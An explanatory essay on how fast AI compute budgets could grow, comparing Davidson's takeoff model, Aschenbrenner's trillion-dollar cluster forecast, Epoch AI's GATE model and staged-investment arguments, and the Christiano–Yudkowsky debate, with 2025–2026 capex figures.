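# Spending overhang: how far and how fast AI budgets could grow

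## What a spending overhang is and where AI spending stands

A spending overhang is the gap between what firms and governments now spend on AI and what they could soon spend if the returns looked decisive. Companies develop AI models by running very large computations on specialized chips. What a model can do depends mainly on its algorithms, its data and the computing power used to develop it, usually called compute. Compute costs money, so a developer's budget limits the size of the models it can train.

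The size of this gap matters for takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing nearly all of it. Better chips and algorithms take years of research, but a developer can raise its budget with one decision. If the gap is wide and spending can rise quickly to close it, a developer could train a far larger model within a year or two, even if chips and algorithms did not improve.

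Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, whose figures date from 2022, compares the compute needed to train two AI systems, one able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) and one able to perform practically all of them. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, the stronger system would take four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more compute to train, though one or eight orders of magnitude would not surprise him. The time needed to close that gap depends on the growth of three things: dollars spent on the largest training run, operations per dollar, and the efficiency of algorithms. An earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra had each of them growing at about 28% a year. These rates are continuously compounded, so they add up to 84% a year, or 0.36 orders of magnitude, and closing the gap would take 11 years.

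Davidson expects spending to grow faster after a "wake-up", the moment when investors or governments grasp AI's potential. Spending on the largest run would then grow at about 97% a year at first. If only that growth rate is changed in Cotra's figures, crossing the distance between the two systems takes about six years. Davidson calls the inputs "wild guesses", so the six-year figure illustrates how much spending growth matters and is not a forecast. In the most abrupt scenario, one actor buys most of a year's output from the chip designer Nvidia or the manufacturer TSMC and makes the largest run 100 times bigger. That purchase would be enough to cross the whole distance if the two systems are only a factor of 100 apart.

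### Four quantities under one name

"AI spending" can refer to several different quantities, and a claim about one often fails for the others.

Yearly industry spending is a flow of dollars, most of which appears in company accounts as capital expenditure (capex), the money a firm spends in a year on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. The compute stock is all the AI chips installed at a given time, built up by that spending. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI computing, uses the Nvidia H100 as its unit because it was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic. On this measure, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take some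 months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

A developer's compute is the part of the stock it can use, whether it owns or rents the chips. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had 1.6 million, and Anthropic had 1.2 million. These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that the five largest hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025.

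Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in one training run, the single continuous computation that produces a model. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the largest run known in mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 3, at around 4e26 FLOP (a 4 followed by 26 zeros). But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Because he says only "most", the largest Claude models could have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread. Even so, industry spending roughly doubled in 2026 while a leading lab built some of its frontier models with less than a quarter of Grok 3's compute.

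### From dollars to operations

An identity connects these quantities:

**training compute = value of the hardware stock × share held by one developer × share of that used in the run × FLOP per second per dollar × seconds × utilization**

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a real run achieves. The value of the stock is the purchase price of the installed hardware. It rises with yearly spending and falls as hardware wears out or becomes obsolete.

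Suppose a developer uses $100 billion of H100-class chips for one run, so that the first three factors multiply to $100 billion. Berg and Ho put the H100 at 2.2e10 FLOP per second per dollar, which gives the chips a combined peak speed of 2.2e21 FLOP per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilization, the run would total about 7.6e27 FLOP, 19 times as much as Grok 3. An H100 performs about 1e15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision assumed here, so the run would need about 2.2 million chips, not far above OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Under two of Berg and Ho's refinements, 8-bit arithmetic would double the result, and setting aside a fifth of the budget for costs other than hardware would reduce it by a fifth.

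The $100 billion is the price of the hardware, not the cost of the run, since the owner still has the chips after a hundred days. If the chips lose value evenly over four years, as Berg and Ho assume, the run uses up 100 of their 1,460 days, or about 7% of the purchase price, which is $7 billion. Google gives its servers useful lives of six years, according to company remarks in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and on that schedule the figure falls below $5 billion. Electricity and staff are additional costs.

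The cost of buying the chips for a training run is about 15 times the cost of using them for that run, on the four-year schedule. A "$10 billion training run" may mean $10 billion of chips or $10 billion of chip use, and the second is a much larger computation. A developer that rents chips pays closer to the cost of use, plus the owner's margin, but someone must first have bought the hardware.

Spending can change the factors of the identity at very different speeds, and the two shares can change fastest. A developer can raise its share of the stock by outbidding other tenants. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer can also raise the share used in the training run without new hardware, by withdrawing chips from serving customers and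 from experiments, which together occupy most of a lab's compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this kind of reallocation might let frontier labs keep multiplying their training compute by five each year for another year or two, even if construction delays held back their total stock.

The stock of chips responds more slowly, because someone has to make the chips, build the data centers and connect the power. Davidson guessed that the world's supply of chips could grow at only about 22% a year even after a wake-up, while the share used for the largest training run could grow at 75% a year.

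The remaining factors depend less on the budget. Epoch AI estimates that FLOP per second per dollar has improved by about 30% a year. This improvement comes mostly from earlier chip research, and a rush of buyers can reverse it by raising prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30% that year. A longer training run gets more operations from the same chips but delays the model, and utilization depends on engineering.

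### How the overhang changes over time

Davidson's version of the overhang is narrower than the gap in total spending. The report splits spending on the largest training run into two factors, global spending on compute and the fraction of global compute used for that run. The room for a quick increase in spending is in the fraction.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, treats the "investment overhang" as a fixed pool of four orders of magnitude. In its model, takeoff begins at a set level of capability. A lab that reaches this level by spending more needs less algorithmic progress to get there, which leaves larger algorithmic gains to be made during takeoff. Spending more now therefore makes takeoff faster if it is near. Davidson objected in a comment that the pool is not fixed. The overhang concerns the share of chips used in the largest run,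 not the share of world output spent on it, so the dollar overhang doubles every couple of years as spending on AI chip production grows. Raising spending early gives the overhang less time to grow.

Suppose the largest run uses 2% of the world's AI chips. If the total stock is worth $500 billion, chips worth $490 billion are being used for other things. If the stock doubles and the run still uses 2%, that figure rises to $980 billion.

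The size of a jump in capability, however, depends more on the multiple than on the dollars, and the multiple is 50 in both cases. It shrinks if the largest run grows faster than the stock. Davidson expected this in 2022, predicting that spending on the largest run would rise about 400-fold by 2030 while the world's total compute, leaving aside improvements in the chips, would rise only about fivefold. That would cut the room for growth from three or four orders of magnitude to one or two. The dollar overhang can therefore grow while the possible jump gets smaller. In the comment, Davidson corrects the assumption of a fixed pool but does not answer the post's argument about unused algorithmic gains.

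### Spending in late 2026

In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected combined capex of $720 to $740 billion for the year, by Fitzgerald's tally of their guidance. In January their guidance had totaled about $640 billion. The market research firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's October forecast that these nine companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

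Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with 3% of US output and almost 1% of world output. Scaling from those ratios gives approximate shares:

| Capex | Amount | Share of US output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, 2026 guidance | $720–740 billion | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Nine companies, 2026 forecast | $957 billion | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Nine companies, 2027 forecast | over $1.5 trillion | 4.5% | 1.4% |

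The last row compares 2027 spending with 2026 output, so its ratios are slightly too high. The US column is only meant to give a sense of scale, since these companies build all over the world and four of them are Chinese. For investment inside the United States, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein 2026) finds that business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells was 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is a reasonable first guess at what AI has added.

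All of these totals include spending on things other than AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter, $51.1 billion, or 65%, went to its cloud division, which also runs ordinary business software for its customers. The company totals also omit some spending, including that of smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave. Adding the labs' own compute bills, such as the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed for 2026, would count the same chips twice, because most of that money is rent on hardware already included in the cloud companies' capex.

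TrendForce expects AI server revenue to reach close to $920 billion in 2027, nearly twice the figure of about $479 billion for 2026, while shipments grow by almost 36%. Revenue per server would therefore rise by roughly 40%. Some of that increase pays for more powerful machines and some for more expensive parts, above all memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts the rise in contract prices for server memory at about 270% in 2026, and memory's share of the large cloud companies' capex at 47% that year and 68% in 2027.

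The 68% figure is hard to believe. Applied to $1.5 trillion, it comes to about $1 trillion, nearly as much as TrendForce forecasts for the whole server market in 2027, including processors. The direction is more credible than the figure, and it marks a change from 2025. Hyperscaler capex grew by 70% that year, but Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute was 2.7 times the previous year's, partly because each dollar bought better chips. More expensive memory now offsets some of that improvement.

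## The case that budgets could jump once returns look decisive

Some researchers expect AI budgets to jump because AI could do work that the world now pays people to do. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it goes to workers. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the lessons of his takeoff model, Davidson estimates from these figures that AI able to take over a fifth of cognitive tasks might add $10 trillion a year. He compares that with yearly spending of about $100 billion on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research. Anyone who came to believe his estimate would find those budgets far too small.

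Rivalry gives governments another reason to spend quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of a few months in AI could decide a military conflict. If he is right, a government that waits for proof of AI's military value before spending more may be defeated by an enemy that didn't wait.

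In the acknowledgments, Davidson thanks the researcher Carl Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas" of the takeoff model, without saying which ones. The numbers that follow are Davidson's.

### Davidson's wake-up

The model has a single trigger. According to Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he worked for, the wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that companies would profit from the change and could complete it within a year. At current wages, those tasks are worth about $3 trillion a year. Davidson mentions that the money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors attracted by impressive demonstrations. The model switches to faster growth rates after the wake-up without simulating either process.

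The rates in the table come from the summary and chapter 4 of the *Takeoff speeds report*. At 97% a year, continuously compounded, spending multiplies by 2.6 each year.

| Spending on | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training run | 75% until 2030, then in line with chip supply | 97%, later 22% | 1% of world output |
| Chips worldwide | about 20% | 22% | 10% of world output |
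| Chip research | 4% | 17% | 1% to 3% of world output |
| AI software research | 20% | 25% | not given |

The 75% figure follows from the 400-fold rise that Davidson predicted for 2022 to 2030. A wake-up before 2030 would therefore speed up an already steep increase. After 2030, the model holds the run's share of the world's chips constant until the wake-up, so growth is about 20% before the wake-up and 97% once it happens.

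Chip supply hardly responds to higher spending. Davidson assumes that after a wake-up buyers would pay for every chip the factories could make, so his dollar figures are a count of chips and leave out price increases. To estimate how fast factories could expand, he takes rough ranges from the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, wartime munitions output and the time needed to build a chip factory. The midpoints of these ranges average 22%. He would be surprised by a figure below 10% or above 40%.

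The jump has to come from an increase in the share of the world's chips used in the largest run. Davidson estimates that this share grew tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. He expects slower growth after a wake-up, because engineers would have to spread one computation over far more chips, and factories would have to switch from making other products. His growth rate of 75% a year roughly doubles the share annually. The draft also uses 110%, which triples it. The share stops growing when the run takes a tenth of the world's yearly computing, for example by using 30% of all chips for four months.

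Davidson bases his ceiling on total spending on the share of output that goes to wages, now about 60%, because chips could take over part of the role of workers. He cuts the 60% to 10% to allow for other costs and for cheaper AI labor, although the draft elsewhere puts the ceiling at 30%. He limits a single training run to a tenth of that 10%, which is 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion. In Cotra's earlier forecast, spending growth slows to 3% a year once a run costs about $200 billion.

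Extra spending can buy more chips much faster than it can improve them. In Davidson's data, each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research went with about five doublings of operations per dollar. But the cumulative total is so large that if growth in annual research spending rose from 5% to 17%, growth in the total would take about eight years to reach 10%. Davidson worries that the model is too cautious here because it leaves out a one-time jump in research budgets.

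### How much of a three-year takeoff comes from spending

The six-year crossing under Cotra's figures assumed that the 97% rate would last. If the largest run's share of chips can grow only tenfold, the fast phase ends after about three years. Davidson's simplest calculation includes this limit. The rising share covers one of the four orders of magnitude, and the other three take about eight years at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Without the rising share, all four would take ten years.

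The full model includes delays that this calculation ignores, and it gives about 12 years with human investment alone. The time falls to five years once AI does part of the research and raises output. Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges. The median was four years, because AI that is easy to build cannot be very far beyond AI that does 20% of tasks. It fell to three years when he allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

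The 12-year figure already includes the wake-up, so these steps do not isolate its effect. They do indicate that the three-year median is due more to AI speeding up research than to bigger budgets. Spending matters most in the fastest cases. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs last 0.8 years or less. Davidson attributes takeoffs of under a year mainly to a short distance combined with plenty of room to raise the largest run's share, and to AI that already does much of the research.

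Davidson's figure of 22% growth in chip supply looks low against recent growth in AI chips. Newly installed compute rose 2.7-fold in 2025, and better chips explain a factor of about 1.3, so the number of chips roughly doubled. But his figure covers chips of all kinds, and AI chips have grown partly by taking factory capacity from other products. As that capacity runs out, growth should slow toward his range. TrendForce's forecast of 36% growth in server shipments for 2027 supports this, though a 2027 server may hold more chips than a 2026 one.

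### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner reaches similar sums by extending trends. His *Situational Awareness* chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts from the machines that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 and assumes that the largest training cluster roughly triples each year. In its projection, total investment doubles each year.

| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Cost of cluster | Power | World AI investment that year |
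|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 0.1 GW | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion |

In this sequence, each tenfold increase in investment earns enough revenue to persuade companies to pay for the next one. Aschenbrenner thought a company such as Google or Microsoft could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026, and that big technology firms would then each invest hundreds of billions. Like Davidson, he saw physical supply as the tighter limit, writing that even in 2024 a lack of power, land and permits held developers back more than unwillingness to spend. He also thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AI that matches human workers.

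Aschenbrenner expected the government to step in later, and abruptly. He thought the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and a national project would be under way by 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power. He bases this on early 2020, when the United States went from dismissing Covid to spending more than 10% of its output within weeks. He also cites the atomic bomb, which got little official support for two years after Einstein's 1939 letter and then a full-scale effort from December 1941.

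Private investment has run ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Even if a third of what TrendForce's nine companies are spending in 2026 has nothing to do with AI, the rest exceeds $500 billion. He expected more than $1 trillion for 2027, and TrendForce's forecast also exceeds $1 trillion, though partly because memory is expensive. The clusters are roughly on schedule. By one estimate, the largest sites of 2026 hold about 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, equivalent to about a million H100s, and draw 900 megawatts. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion a year in June 2025, some months later than his trend implied.

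In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that companies turned to natural gas for power, as Aschenbrenner had urged. Meta ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5-gigawatt site in Louisiana. Companies did not follow his advice to stay out of the Gulf states, and a data center planned to reach 5 gigawatts is under construction in the United Arab Emirates.

Training runs have not kept pace with the hardware. If training compute had grown by half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's roughly 2e25 FLOP, it would have reached about 2e27 FLOP in 2026, but most of that year's Claude models used less than 1e26. Hardware was not the constraint. Berg and Ho's study of a possible national project, which uses newer data, finds that a data center of the size expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated.

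As of December 2026, the government project has not happened. The leading labs are still separate companies, and Congress has not appropriated trillions for chips or power. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so he could still be right. Private firms have doubled their spending each year, as he predicted, but this would also happen if investors were putting in more money after each good result. His prediction that governments would cause a sudden jump remains untested.

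### Why GATE recommends $25 trillion

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), calculates how much the world should invest in AI under given assumptions. One part models how investment produces compute and better algorithms, another how compute automates tasks, and a third how automated tasks produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how the future will unfold.

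*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that this planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025. That is 24% of world output, roughly the share the world invests in everything, from housing to roads. It is also 26 times what the nine companies are spending in 2026.

Potlogea and Ho explain the figure by how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that after full automation. If AI captured all of it, bringing full automation forward by six months would be worth $25 trillion, before counting any growth in output.

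The result depends heavily on what the planner knows. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version with a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, and with developers capturing only part of the value of their research. First-year investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. Reducing the share of research value that developers capture made almost no difference by itself, possibly because it doesn't change the return on chips and data centers.

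Real investors also differ from the planner in that a company counts only its own profit as a return, while the planner counts every gain to consumers. The planner has no competitors and doesn't need to persuade lenders or shareholders to invest a quarter of world output. GATE therefore supports the premise about the value of automation, but it does not model rivalry, which finally pushes governments to act in Aschenbrenner's argument.

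GATE does make it costly to build up capital quickly. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, calls its assumptions about these costs controversial, though he values the model as a starting point for argument. The model probably sets these costs too low, since its planner still chooses to spend $25 trillion at once. The whole chip industry took in about $550 billion in 2022, and no budget could have bought 45 times that amount of useful equipment three years later.

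Epoch's own staff doubt the figure. Potlogea and Ho write that they do not know why the model's investment is so far above the real level, and that investors may see a flaw in the model. They consider several explanations, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits and the difficulty of automating physical work. They also think it extremely unlikely that world output will grow by 23% in 2027, as the default version predicts. Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as conditional on its assumptions, not as the organization's forecasts.

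Potlogea and Ho nevertheless take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, because the best level of investment is far above the actual level even in the more cautious version. This is weak support because both versions assume a planner and the same costs of fast construction, so comparing them cannot reveal an error in either assumption.

### Objections to the wake-up model

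A critic who read the code of Davidson's model found that raising the compute needed for the hardest tasks can, strangely, lower the compute needed for the easiest. The code derives the compute needed for early automation from two numbers, the compute needed for full automation and the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Suppose researchers learn that the last tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they had thought, while 20% automation is as hard as before. With Davidson's central figures, the requirement for 5% automation then falls about twelvefold, and the wake-up and the investment boom it brings come roughly two and a half years earlier.

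Davidson answered that the two ends should be related, because if tasks lie close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they probably lie close together below it too. This is a reason to expect some link, but not the specific one in the code, and the date of the wake-up depends on which link the model uses.

The 6% threshold is also hard to observe because it depends on what AI could profitably do within a year, which may be far more than its current revenue reflects. Davidson concedes that the share of tasks AI can perform is difficult to measure, and what investors see is revenue and demonstrations. The nine companies doubled their capex in 2026 even though no one could say whether AI had passed 6%, which suggests that budgets respond to many smaller signals rather than a single threshold.

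Other objections concern what the money can buy. Davidson himself notes that new researchers may need years before they contribute at the frontier, and that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because they duplicate one another's work. One reviewer thought the model still underestimated this waste, since a boom attracts investors who cannot tell good projects from bad. A much harsher penalty for duplicated effort moved the model's forecast for full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter replied that most fields of research have secretive competitors and ill-informed investors, and found that other plausible settings delayed full automation by only two or three years.

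The same reviewer argued that automation would raise output by less than it does in the model, leaving less money for AI. Davidson pointed out that AI investment can grow even if output does not, as long as it takes up a larger share of output. The reviewer accepted this. Over the last two years, AI spending has risen much faster than the economy, which supports Davidson's point.

A harder problem for the model is that its wake-up never reverses. Once automation crosses the threshold, spending grows until it reaches a ceiling. The critic of the code describes a different scenario, in which AI automates the easy tasks, stalls on the rest for lack of good data, and loses its investors. The early years of that scenario would look just like the start of a takeoff, with the same 6% of tasks automated and the same surge in budgets. Investors who cannot tell the two apart have a reason to commit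 their money in stages.

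## The case that budgets rise in steps as investors wait for results

In its 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI argues that investors will raise AI budgets in stages because the possible loss is so large. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data center needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much, or about $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's yearly output. Nobody knows whether the resulting models would earn that money back.

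Epoch AI therefore expects investors to split the increase into tenfold steps. After each step, the developer trains a model and sells access to it, and investors look at the revenue before they pay for the next step. If the first step from Colossus disappoints, investors will have spent about $100 billion instead of $10 trillion. Engineers also want to know how well an algorithm works with ten times more compute before they build for a hundred times more. Larger projects take longer to build, so the wait before each funding decision grows with every step.

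### Altman's $7 trillion

Epoch AI gives the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, trying to raise money for chip production. In January 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024) described a venture seeking billions of dollars. About three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who put the sum at up to $7 trillion and said Altman was talking to investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates. Daniel (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. It was also more than twice the value of Microsoft, then the most valuable American company at $3.1 trillion (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI reports that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

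The episode is weak evidence of how investors handle uncertain returns. The sum was an upper limit in a press report, not an offer that investors studied and turned down. It also equaled 13 years of the whole industry's sales, so a manufacturer could doubt that anyone could spend it, however much AI might earn.

Spending since then is better evidence. By TrendForce's figures, the nine companies it covers will spend nearly $3 trillion from 2025 to 2027, in yearly budgets that they can still cut. But the steps are much smaller than tenfold and come faster than Epoch AI's scheme suggests. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their 2026 plans during the year, before most of the data centers they were paying for could have earned anything. They were probably reacting to demand for their existing models.

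### What waiting is worth

A small example shows when an investor should wait. Suppose a project costs 1,000 and pays either 1,600 or nothing, with equal chances. Committing now is worth 0.5 × 1,600 − 1,000 = −200 on average. If a trial costing 10 could reveal the outcome first, the investor would build the project only in the half of cases where it succeeds, gaining 600 each time. The trial is worth 0.5 × 600 − 10 = 290 on average, because it avoids spending 1,000 on a failure.

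If the chance of success is 0.9, committing now is worth 440 and running the trial first is worth 530, so waiting is still better if the delay doesn't reduce the payoff. But a rival may take customers in the meantime. If the delay reduces the payoff by a fraction *d*, running the trial first is worth 530 − 1,440*d*, and committing now is better once *d* exceeds about 6%.

| Chance of success | Commit now | Trial first, if delay costs nothing | Loss from delay above which committing is better |
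|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −200 | 290 | none |
| 70% | 120 | 410 | 26% |
| 80% | 280 | 470 | 15% |
| 90% | 440 | 530 | 6% |
| 95% | 520 | 560 | 3% |

An investor who is only 50% confident should not commit, however strong the rivalry, because the project loses money on average even if it starts today. Rivalry starts to matter when the evidence is good. If delay reduces the payoff by 8%, an investor who is 87% confident should run the trial and spend 10, while one who is 88% confident should build at once and spend 1,000. One more encouraging result can then multiply spending by a hundred. Competing firms see much of the same evidence, and each firm that commits increases how much the others lose by waiting, so several could switch at about the same time, making total spending jump instead of rising gradually.

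The example assumes a very cheap trial, but one of Epoch AI's tenfold steps would cost 100, a tenth of the project. At 90% confidence, a trial at that price is worth 440, the same as committing now, even with no rival. The example also leaves out the revenue from a smaller model, which may pay for itself. But investors would learn less from a real step than from the example's trial, because sales of one model are only partial evidence of what a model ten times larger would earn. Their confidence may therefore never get near 90%.

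### When competition shrinks the payoff

Rivals can also discourage spending, because a firm's willingness to spend depends on how much of the payoff it expects to keep. If two firms both build the project and split the 1,600, each pays 1,000 to receive 800, so neither should build even if the technology is certain to work.

One commenter on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), whose growth rates Davidson later revised, called their own expectations about short-term spending "strangely bimodal", with two likely scenarios and little in between. In the first, AI companies have strong protection against competitors, so they replace human labor, reinvest the revenue in better AI, and soon pay more than $1 billion for a single training run. In the second, competitors copy each product quickly and prices fall until nobody makes a profit. Many small systems then duplicate one another's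 work, and companies might not attempt another $100 million run after the first one that loses money. The commenter had leaned heavily toward the first scenario, but early evidence from AI startups was making the second look more likely.

Another reader thought the same evidence could support the opposite conclusion, because startups had to keep retraining their models as their customers' data changed, and that expense might keep competitors out. Cotra doubted that expectations should have two peaks. She replied that the industry could end up anywhere between perfect competition and monopoly, and that a few large firms with some power over prices seemed most plausible.

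*Are we in an AI overhang?*, a 2020 forum post, predicted that OpenAI's GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger within months, which did not happen. The post also considered the same reason spending might slow, noting that drug companies can patent new drugs but trained models have no such protection, so competition could push profits toward zero. It predicted that this would matter little while AI still had plenty of human work to replace.

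The industry now looks most like Cotra's middle case. A few labs of similar size compete, yet spending still doubled in 2026. But a firm can raise its budget for years before it finds out how much of the payoff it will keep, so the stall the commenter feared could still come, with far more than $100 million at stake.

### Christiano's argument that money arrives early

In Epoch AI's account, investors raise spending in steps because they cannot foresee the returns. If they could, a different argument against a late jump in spending would apply. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy.

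Suppose a developer can raise a large sum to build an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile to raise half as much for a system that could only transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. Investors who foresee this will fund the earlier system, and the same reasoning applies to each system before it. By the time an AI that could take over the world is within reach, competitors have already spent heavily and the overhang has mostly closed.

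Spending can grow quickly without sudden jumps. If the sums in this illustration kept doubling every six months, spending would grow fourfold a year and a hundredfold in a little over three years. Even Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, whereas doubling takes more than 23 years at 3% annual growth.

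Recent budgets fit the argument, since AI has already attracted a good deal of money even though no AI can yet do most human work. But, as with Aschenbrenner's forecast, budgets would also have risen if firms had simply responded to each year's sales.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance much more abruptly than Christiano does, objected in a 2021 debate with him that a nearly finished technology may earn almost nothing. A driving system that handles 99% of situations has little economic value if the remaining 1% cause crashes. Regulation can also keep a useful system off the market. In either case, the earlier version doesn't earn the six months of profits that were supposed to attract investment to it. A board may then not be persuaded to invest heavily until a later system produces results, when a much larger one is already possible.

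Christiano answered that such thresholds are rare among technologies with large effects. The first airplanes, for example, were of little use and became important only as an industry improved them. He also thought a sudden advance was less likely in a field that had already received heavy investment, because people would have found the easy improvements. Both replies fit AI better in 2026 than in 2018, since models now earn substantial revenue and the field is no longer short of money. They are weaker if full automation depends on some ability that current models lack, because investors would then get little warning from the revenue of existing products.

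### What could break the gradual path

Epoch AI accepts that investors might not have to wait for a model to go on sale. Benchmarks could become better guides to economic value, or researchers could find scaling laws for productivity, formulas that predict how much more useful work a larger model would do. Either would shorten the wait between steps and remove the reason Epoch AI gives for investors to go slowly. How budgets then rose would depend on how suddenly the forecasts became convincing. If forecasts improved a little each year, budgets would rise early and smoothly, as Christiano expects. If experiments on small models suddenly convinced investors that a model 1,000 times larger would be profitable, they could skip the steps in between.

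Investors can also keep funding a large project after the evidence turns against it. Suppose an investor has spent 600 on the project that costs 1,000 and pays 1,600 if it succeeds. Spending the remaining 400 is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25%, whereas starting the project required a chance above 62.5%. An investor who began at 90% should therefore continue even if bad news cuts the chance to 30%. If the unfinished project could be sold for 300, finishing it would require a chance of at least 44%.

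Data centers take long enough to build for this to matter. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data center to be ready only in late 2029 or 2030, after four to five years of work. AI developers will release several generations of models in that time. But companies usually build such sites in phases, so they can finish one building and cancel the next. Construction commitments keep spending high after bad news, but they do not explain a sudden rise.

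A sudden change of belief could cause a jump in spending. Epoch AI describes investors who learn from one product at a time, and Christiano describes investors who see the returns coming years ahead. In the worked example, spending jumps when confidence crosses a threshold, and one striking demonstration might push many investors across it together. Yudkowsky pointed out that even financial markets, where anyone can profit by acting early, were slow to react to Covid in 2020 and to the troubles of the Chinese property developer Evergrande in 2021. Only a few firms can commit tens of billions of dollars to AI, so he saw even less reason to expect their investment to anticipate events smoothly. The Evergrande case is mild, since the wider market had fallen by only about 1.5% over those days.

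Christiano does not rule out an abrupt change either, and gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate. That figure covers every cause, including better algorithms that need no extra money, so the chance he would give to a jump in spending alone could be much lower.

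## The case that most of the slack has already been used

Some analysts think most of the possible growth in AI budgets has already happened, whereas the arguments for a sudden jump and for gradual steps both depend on budgets still having a long way to rise. These analysts argue that AI has improved quickly largely because companies paid for ever larger computers, and that companies can keep doing this for only a few more years.

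OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov expected a data center in Abilene, Texas, to hold 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026, with about 160 times the combined speed, which is growth of 3.55 times a year. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest. The cost of a system for training the largest models grew 2.35 times a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026.

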